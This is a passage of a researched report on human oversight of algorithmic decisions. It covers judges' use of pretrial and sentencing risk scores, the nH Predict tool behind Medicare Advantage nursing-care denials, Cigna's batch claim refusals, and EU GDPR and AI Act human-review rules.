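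The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. They did not differ from their colleagues in experience, gender, race, political party or whether they had a law degree, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The researchers could identify only roughly which judges belonged to that group.

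The better and weaker judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were harsher on people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges relied more on supervision and on conditions concerning drugs and alcohol. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance than the weaker ones to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford, and less to demographic factors such as race.

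The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, even though a different judge had usually released that person. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases.

A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges are not just luck. A court could therefore give better-performing judges more freedom to override the risk scores, but it would need thousands of cases to identify those judges and would probably misclassify a few.

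### Recommendations that lost their effect

Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. Release without money bail became the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could overrule it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by four points, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time.

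The law had a larger effect on how people were released. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose 13 points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson's study of more than a million Kentucky cases, also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with releases.

Virginia introduced a similar tool for sentencing, when judges can consider punishment as well as risk. From 2002, the tool identified low-risk people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences and recommended an alternative to prison or jail, or at least a shorter term. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the tool's influence by comparing people just on either side of the cutoff, who were otherwise much alike. Those who narrowly qualified for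 the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

Even so, judges followed only 44 per cent of these recommendations. Total incarceration for such offences did not change, because people with higher scores got longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

The gap at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and later became hard to distinguish from zero. Over a longer period, the share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative sentence gradually fell from 45–50 per cent to 35–40 per cent. The novelty may have worn off, or judges may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful; one judge, speaking to researchers, compared using it to going to a psychic.

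Judges also have a reason to be stricter than the tool. Voters may hear about a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but they rarely hear about someone jailed needlessly. Voters elect the judges of the main trial courts in Kentucky, and the legislature appoints and reappoints them in Virginia. In New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges, jail populations fell sharply after a broader bail law that included risk assessment. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote and then went back to normal, while misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

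### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers decided at random whether a judge would see the PSA in each case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that they assigned cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues describe the trial as the first real-world test of its kind on risk scores and judges. Their first analysis covered one judge.

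*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis by a team that includes Imai, uses slightly updated data on 1,891 cases. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying. The table combines the paper's counts.

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
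| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Random assignment deals with the missing outcomes differently from comparing judges. It lets researchers measure whether the score reduces errors without knowing how many errors there are. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 defendants would behave well on a signature bond. With the PSA hidden, the judge gives a bond to 560 of them and needlessly demands cash from the other 140. With the PSA shown, she gives a bond to 575 and demands cash from 125, which is 15 fewer. Researchers don't know the true number, but if it were 750 instead of 700, the needless demands would be 190 and 175, and the difference would still be 15.

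Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing a judge recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not significantly reduce the judge's errors. They also estimated that following every recommendation automatically would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made, whether measured by missed court dates or new violent crime. Most of the additional errors came from requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

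This does not necessarily contradict the result from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat most judges. Angelova and colleagues compared the algorithm and the judges at the same release rate, whereas the Wisconsin analysis used the tool's recommendations as they stood, which were for cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the judge. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend detaining too many of them. The two studies also covered different tools, and the single Wisconsin judge may have been unusually good.

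### Do judges rely on the score too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" on risk scores, although people who worry about automation bias expect judges to defer to a number that looks scientific. Judges often override recommendations, the Wisconsin trial found no significant effect on errors, and the tool's influence in Virginia shrank over time. The judges seem to have behaved quite differently from the radiologists whose accuracy fell when an AI tool gave them wrong suggestions.

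A judge's rate of agreement with a tool is poor evidence of how much she relies on it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time, but in the trial's figures that is the rate of agreement when the judge could not see the score. Showing her the score raised agreement by only about 6 points.

The finding also doesn't rule out automation bias. A judge could reject half of all recommendations and still accept incorrect ones too readily. To detect this, researchers would need cases like the ones created by the fault in Allegheny's tool.

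Some evidence suggests that a recommendation affects judges even when it contains no new information. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detain. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that judges' decisions changed although the algorithm's predictions had not.

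Albright suggests that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if the defendant commits a crime. A judge who follows the recommendation for that reason may already have studied the whole file, so telling her to check the output more carefully would achieve little.

### Mistake or mercy

These studies mostly evaluate an override by whether the defendant later missed court or reoffended. But a judge may accept that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 40-year-old and still jail only the older man, because she thinks the younger one is less to blame or has more to lose. By that measure, her decision would count as a bad prediction even if she had predicted the risk correctly.

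The Virginia study suggests that this happens often. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while five or more previous spells in prison or jail added nine. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be lenient to those under 23. They were also more lenient to women and unemployed people. Stevenson and Doleac built their own prediction of reoffending and found that it did not explain why judges departed from the recommendations, so the judges were probably not just correcting errors in the score.

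The tool's introduction raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and full compliance would have raised it by 15. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call judges' departures from the tool's recommendations "suggestive of alternative objectives" and estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall while lengthening sentences for the young. Whether the judges' leniency justified its harms is a moral question that can't be settled with a reoffending rate.

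Judges' discretion to depart from recommendations allowed for mercy, but probably also for prejudice. Among Virginia offenders not recommended for an alternative sentence, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to show leniency to Black offenders than to white offenders with the same score and recommended sentence.

The objection is weaker for the mid-Atlantic city, where the law requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also tested it. If judges did worse than the algorithm only because they spared young defendants, they should have done well in comparisons among defendants of similar age. But at least 74 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm within every group tested, including groups defined by age, race, education and the seriousness of the charge. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its harm made almost no difference.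 These checks could miss a judge who spares parents of small children, but mercy can't explain why judges jail more people after someone unconnected to those people commits a violent crime.

Written reasons would help separate the two kinds of override. "He is less risky than the score suggests" is a prediction that a court can check against later cases. "He is risky, but he would lose his job if jailed" is a value judgement that other people can debate or a higher court can review. Virginia requires judges to explain any sentence outside the state's guidelines, but the tool's recommendation only adds a more lenient option to those guidelines. A judge may therefore have to give a reason for sparing a high-scoring 19-year-old, but not for jailing a low-scoring defendant within the usual range.

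## The nH Predict tool and refusals of care for older patients

Managers at naviHealth, a company that helps insurers decide how long to pay for older patients' nursing care, set targets for how closely staff should follow a computer's estimate. American judges, by contrast, can usually depart from a risk score without answering to a manager.

NaviHealth works for Medicare Advantage insurers. Medicare is the US public health insurance scheme, mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicare Advantage plans are a private alternative within it. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they generally keep more money when they pay for less care. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. It renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand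 over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

The disputes concern post-acute care, the nursing and therapy people need after leaving hospital. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023. An insurer can refuse to pay for the admission, after a check known as prior authorisation, or stop paying partway through the stay. The naviHealth tool, nH Predict, mainly affects the decision to stop paying, but most of the published figures are about admissions.

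### How the estimate works

A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to use a spoon or the toilet. nH Predict searches a database of 6 million past patients for similar people. It then estimates how many days the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and when they should leave. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described this process in a 2023 investigation, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

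The estimate is based on an average, according to STAT. Suppose ten similar patients stayed for 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 18, 24 and 40 days. Their average stay is 16 days, so an estimate of 16 would be exactly right for the group. But if the insurer had stopped paying for everyone after 16 days, the three who stayed longest would have lost a total of 34 days of care.

The tool's estimates are also based on how long past patients stayed, not how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance, and the algorithm learns from those departures. The estimates could also be too long, because nursing homes long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary. If naviHealth adds new cases to the database, every stay that ends because an insurer stopped paying will shorten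 later estimates. As of 2023 the company had published no study of the tool's accuracy and had not disclosed exactly where the data came from.

### One patient, from estimate to appeal

Dolores Millam broke her leg in the summer of 2020 and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on 3 August. Her doctor had ordered her to stay off the leg for at least six weeks, but the algorithm estimated that she would need 15 days in the nursing home. The table combines naviHealth's usual process with STAT's account of her case.

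| Who could intervene | What they could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Case manager | Recommend more days | The estimate had her leaving about 18 August |
| Company doctor | Approve more days or refuse them | Notice that payment had ended came a couple of days after that date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday |
| Insurer, on first appeal | Reverse the refusal | Upheld it |
| Livanta, an outside contractor, on second appeal | Reverse the refusal | Upheld it, finding no medical need for daily skilled nursing |
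| Judge | Order the insurer to pay | Ruled on 25 November that the insurer should pay in full |

When the notice came, Millam could not put weight on her left leg, and staff were moving her with a hoist. Her daughter made about 100 phone calls to find out why payment had stopped and where her mother could go. Millam stayed until late October and ran up a bill of almost $40,000. The judge reversed the refusal about a month after she got home. UnitedHealthcare declined to discuss the case, citing privacy rules.

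In 2019 Frances Walter, aged 85, was recovering from a shattered shoulder, and nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, although her notes recorded that she was in extreme pain and could not dress or use the toilet without help. Records show that two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate when asserting that she had recovered enough to lose her coverage. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

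NaviHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. Walter's case is consistent with that in a narrow sense, because a doctor reviewed her file. But the doctor used the estimate as a reason for the coverage decision, which is hard to reconcile with the company's description of the tool as a planning guide for families and carers.

### Staff targets of 3 per cent, then 1 per cent

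Internal documents obtained by STAT show that in 2022 naviHealth expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the estimated days. For 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if ten patients had estimates totalling 100 days, the target was to keep their combined stays to less than 101 days.

One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with an estimate of 17 days. If all 27 had the same estimate, the total would be 459 days and the margin would be less than five days. A nursing home association told the Senate about a patient with an estimate of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. Those 16 extra days would be more than three times the margin for all 27 patients, so the case manager would exceed it unless others left early.

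Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for late paperwork and missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target. She and two other former case managers said that when they dared to request longer stays, the company usually refused.

The company replied that it based the target on company-wide data, used it as one of several measures, and did not apply it to any individual patient's care. An average does not determine any one patient's care, but a case manager can only meet it through decisions about individual patients. The former employees' accounts of discipline are harder to verify than the targets, which appear in the company's own documents.

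The targets applied to the case managers, who can recommend a refusal but can't issue one. They also prepare the file for the doctor who makes that decision. If a case manager doesn't ask for more days because of her target, she removes a check before the doctor sees the case. The targets gave people who knew enough to spot a mistake a reason not to act on it, as happened in the Robodebt office that ranked staff by debts raised.

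The volume of work also weakened the doctors' check. When case managers complained in 2021 that one doctor kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor told them the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it trains its doctors to read every document in a case and that it was unaware of these complaints.

Winning an appeal might gain a patient only a few days. A former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could restart its review. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in 2022 and lost a third, which came a few days after the second. He arrived home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth said it may refuse care to the same patient again because an obstacle to going home, such as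 the lack of a wheelchair ramp, has been removed, or because it disagrees with the outside contractor.

### What the Senate documents show

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4 per cent in 2019 to 12.6 per cent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled these requests for the insurer. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for all kinds of care barely changed.

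The timing suggests that handing the work to naviHealth contributed to the increase, but not that nH Predict caused it. The rates cover admissions, which UnitedHealthcare says the tool never decided. An internal presentation from 2022 said that a coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after hospital. The company told the subcommittee that if this meant the tool decided admissions, the presentation was wrong. Two people who had worked at naviHealth told STAT that the company used the tool to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023.

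UnitedHealthcare also refuses many requests for care without using nH Predict. In June 2024 it turned down 66 per cent of requests for stays in inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41 per cent at 16 smaller insurers, according to a letter from two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). NaviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals. Removing the tool would therefore probably leave many of the disputed refusals in place.

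The subcommittee's documents describe other software too. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person. Reviews became faster and refusals became more common. According to the minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence that reviewers had previously missed. That could be true, since more refusals don't necessarily mean worse decisions. Another group at the company discussed using machine learning to identify refusals that patients were likely to appeal, with the stated aim of getting the decision right earlier. But if staff rechecked only those cases, they would miss wrong refusals that patients were unlikely to appeal.

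### The lawsuit and the company's answer

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors, knowing it had a 90 per cent error rate, according to WSFL-TV's *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care*. The complaint bases this figure on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains. One of the patients, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

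UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool". It says about 2,000 care coordinators may approve care but not refuse it, and refer any case they can't approve to one of about 122 doctors. Those doctors have eight to twelve weeks of training and, the company says, review each patient's clinical information individually.

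In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make these decisions, so the remaining dispute is about whether they did. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid its coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The company can withhold the source code and data, which the court considered irrelevant to the contract claims. The court could therefore determine who made the decisions without determining how accurate the tool's estimates were.

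No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action. By autumn, the parties were still preparing to argue whether the families can sue on behalf of other members.

### Why a 90 per cent reversal rate is not a 90 per cent error rate

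People choose whether to appeal, so successful appeals are weak evidence about the refusals that nobody challenged. If there were 10,000 refusals, the alleged rates of appeal and reversal would mean that patients appealed 20 and won 18. The table shows how many of the 10,000 could be wrong, assuming that every reversal corrected a real error and every refusal upheld on appeal was correct.

| Assumption about the 9,980 refusals nobody appealed | Wrong refusals in total | Error rate |
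|---|---|---|
| None was wrong | 18 | 0.18% |
| 10% were wrong | 1,016 | About 10% |
| 90% were wrong, as among the appeals | 9,000 | 90% |
| All were wrong | 9,998 | 99.98% |

The appeals alone are compatible with every row of the table, because they don't show whether the patients with the strongest cases are the ones who appeal. If they are, the true rate would be below 90 per cent. But the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and the least energy to pursue them, particularly if they have no relative who can make 100 phone calls.

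Real figures for nursing home admissions give a narrower range because more people appeal. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 and published the results in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, gives the counts. The insurers refused about 13,500 of 109,400 requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 2,445 refusals and won 2,313, or 95 per cent. If every overturned refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right, between 17 and 99 per cent of all the refusals were wrong, depending on the ones nobody appealed.

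UnitedHealth received 42 per cent of these appeals and reversed the refusal in 99.7 per cent of them. This raised the overall rate, but the other insurers still reversed about 91 per cent of the refusals appealed to them. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the appealed refusals that naviHealth had issued on their behalf. The rate was lower for long-term care hospitals, where insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed refusals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

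A reversal doesn't always mean that the original decision was wrong on the information available. The insurers' trade association told Healthcare Dive that many refusals result from paperwork problems, such as incorrect information from a doctor. KFF adds that an insurer may give in because an unresolved appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's public quality rating. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the refusal was right either, since Millam lost twice before she won.

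Even 17 per cent would be serious, since a refusal delays post-acute care by five to six days on average. But estimating the error rate requires reviewing a random sample of all refusals, not just those that were appealed. The inspector general did this for a sample from 2019 and found that 13 per cent of refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's rules, according to staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That sample covered many kinds of care, and post-acute care was among the areas most prone to wrongful refusals, so the rate for nursing homes may well be higher. The 13 per cent figure is still much better evidence than the 90 per cent in the lawsuit.

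### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, another large insurer, used a separate system called PxDx, which checked whether the tests and treatments on a claim were on Cigna's list of those acceptable for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on refusing mismatched claims in batches. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

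Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests and does not use artificial intelligence. The company also said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. This makes PxDx less dangerous than ending a nursing home stay, though a patient may still get an unexpected bill. A doctor can't read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the signature adds no medical judgement to the list, though a quick check could be reasonable if the list were always right. On 30 October 2026, Cigna members asked a California court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

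### What the rules now require

The federal Medicare agency tightened its rules in 2023, effective January 2024. Medicare Advantage insurers must decide whether care is necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, and may use their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. The agency told STAT that an algorithm may help predict the length of a stay, but that an insurer can't end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician has to reassess the patient first.

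Since January 2025, California has required that a doctor or another qualified clinician, rather than an AI tool, make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. It was the first state to pass such a law. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. These laws give little protection to people in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state rules for those plans.

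The federal government is also bringing AI into traditional Medicare, which rarely requires prior authorisation. Its WISeR pilot began in six states in January 2026 and covers a short list of treatments, including skin substitutes and some knee surgery. Private companies use AI to review requests for these treatments, but only a human clinician can refuse one. The companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, adjusted for quality, so the clinicians work for businesses that gain from refusals.

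### What a clinician's signature changes

UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS told the Senate that only human reviewers could issue final refusals. A law that only requires a clinician to decide would therefore have required nothing new of them. A doctor was involved when Walter lost her coverage, and Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches.

The federal rule requires more, because a doctor who simply adopts the estimate has not considered the patient's circumstances. But UnitedHealthcare refused 12.9 per cent of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, five months after the rule took effect, compared with 12.6 per cent in 2022. If the rule had made doctors much more willing to approve admissions, the rate should have fallen. The 2024 figure covers only one month of admissions, not stays already under way, and insurers say they have since dropped many prior authorisation requirements.

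Changing what staff are allowed to decide can matter more than requiring another person's approval. Until November 2023, naviHealth's front-line clinicians could not approve rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. They had to send those requests to company doctors, who usually refused them, according to one current and one former employee. (NaviHealth disputed this and said the cases were complex.) The company then let front-line staff approve requests that met the criteria in another software tool. This probably helped patients, but in June 2024 the 19 insurers and their contractors still refused 40 per cent of requests from nursing home residents, compared with 11 per cent from everyone else.

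To make the doctor's review a real check, an insurer could drop the length-of-stay target and have the doctor judge the patient before seeing the estimate. Regulators could audit random samples of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. They could also require new clinical evidence before an insurer refuses further care to a patient who has just won an appeal. In July 2026 the two senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients who won an appeal to stay in a nursing facility later received another notice ending their coverage, and how soon.

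## The European Union's human oversight rules and a test of their main assumption

Under some American rules, only a clinician can make the final decision to refuse care. European Union law covers a much wider range of decisions and will soon specify what their human reviewers must be able to do. The law assumes that reviewers with those abilities will catch unfair outputs. When the EU's own researchers tested this assumption, professionals in hiring and banking followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

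### When a score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 prohibits decisions that rely solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. According to the National Law Review, there are exceptions when the person consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. A specific law can also authorise such decisions. Under the consent and contract exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

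The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A bank could have an employee click "refuse" whenever a credit agency's score is low. The bank could then say that a person made the decision, and the agency could say that it only supplied the score.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued much the same before the EU's Court of Justice. A person known as OQ had been refused a bank loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the credit score. SCHUFA replied that any harm came from the bank's independent decision. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It also warned of a gap in legal protection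 if only the bank's step counted as a decision, since the bank could hardly explain a score it hadn't calculated.

Under the ruling, whether the law applies depends on how people use a score, not on who signs the letter. But the ruling doesn't define "strongly", and reliance is hard to measure. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the algorithm's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That looks like heavy reliance, but some of the agreement may be coincidence, as it was for the Wisconsin judge who often agreed with a risk score without seeing it. To tell, a court would need to know what the officers would have decided without the tool.

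The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling. A token click therefore shouldn't count as involvement, much as in the SCHUFA ruling. But solely automated decisions are now generally lawful in the UK if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Much will depend on how "meaningful" is interpreted. For example, it is unclear whether HMRC's child benefit suspensions would count as having meaningful human involvement, since staff made them without first checking payroll records.

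### What reviewers must be able to do

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists some of these, including systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The table applies the five abilities from the European Commission's *Article 14* to the caseworker reviewing the cleaner's rent claim.

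| What the reviewer must be able to do | What this could mean for the caseworker |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the program can't recognise two months' wages in one report |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a run of correct refusals may make her check less carefully |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that "mismatch" means two figures differ, not that the claimant lied |
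| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can approve the claim |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She can halt the refusals due to go out at midnight |

The act might not cover her program, because its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. A simple comparison of two income figures would probably fall outside it, as would Robodebt's averaging formula. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such software.

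Of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose, Article 14 covers fitting intentions least, and these depend heavily on the reviewer's employer. The duty on automation bias has a similar weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. A software company can put a warning in the manual, but it can't control how quickly a caseworker has to clear files. The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias caused a wrongful refusal, someone would have to show that the caseworker would have decided differently without the program.

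Helping reviewers interpret an output can backfire, because a simple explanation can make a mistake more persuasive. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When a program recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. An organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match is most likely to lead to someone being detained, EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider two checks disproportionate.

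### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Public bodies may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about them.

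The duties in Article 26 could help a reviewer whose employer punishes overrides, since it is hard to argue that she has authority if using it damages her career. They are vaguer about how much time she must be given. "Necessary support" might include enough time to read a file, but the article sets no limit on a reviewer's workload.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a dispute that reaches court. Robodebt began in 2015, and the cases that ended it reached the Federal Court in 2019. The duty covers only what the system records, which may not include what the reviewer saw on screen.

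### An explanation for the affected person

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so the right would still apply if a caseworker approved the decision.

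AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues in an analysis that the right to an explanation in Article 86 may have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by a similar right in the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but Article 86 does not give anyone a right to a new decision.

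Under EU rules, a token reviewer can leave the affected person worse off than no reviewer. If a bank's software refuses a loan automatically, the applicant can usually demand that a person review the decision. If an employee clicks to confirm the refusal, the applicant may have a right only to an explanation, unless a court applies the SCHUFA ruling and treats the software's score as the real decision.

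### A ban that no reviewer can lift

The EU bans some AI systems even if a human oversees them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces the act's ban on using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), gives examples, including call centres that use webcams and voice recognition to track their employees' anger, and systems that monitor the attention of students or teachers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce the act's bans since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's turnover.

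The safety exception could become a loophole if a call centre can claim that it monitors anger to protect its staff. The ban also covers only workplaces and education. A benefits office that analysed claimants' voices for distress would probably fall outside it, because the claimants are neither its workers nor its students. The act would instead treat the software as high-risk and require human oversight.

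The EDPS thinks organisations should reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. If a program can't reliably infer a job applicant's feelings from her face, a reviewer has no better information to correct it with.

### Delayed until 2027 and 2028

Most of the act's oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before the first deadline.

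| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The European Union explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. It did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 or 86, but it weakened a more general duty on training. Organisations now have to support their staff's understanding of AI, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

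The high-risk rules are lenient toward older systems. If a company first sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting those rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to release products early and then avoid changing them, even if a better screen for reviewers would make oversight easier.

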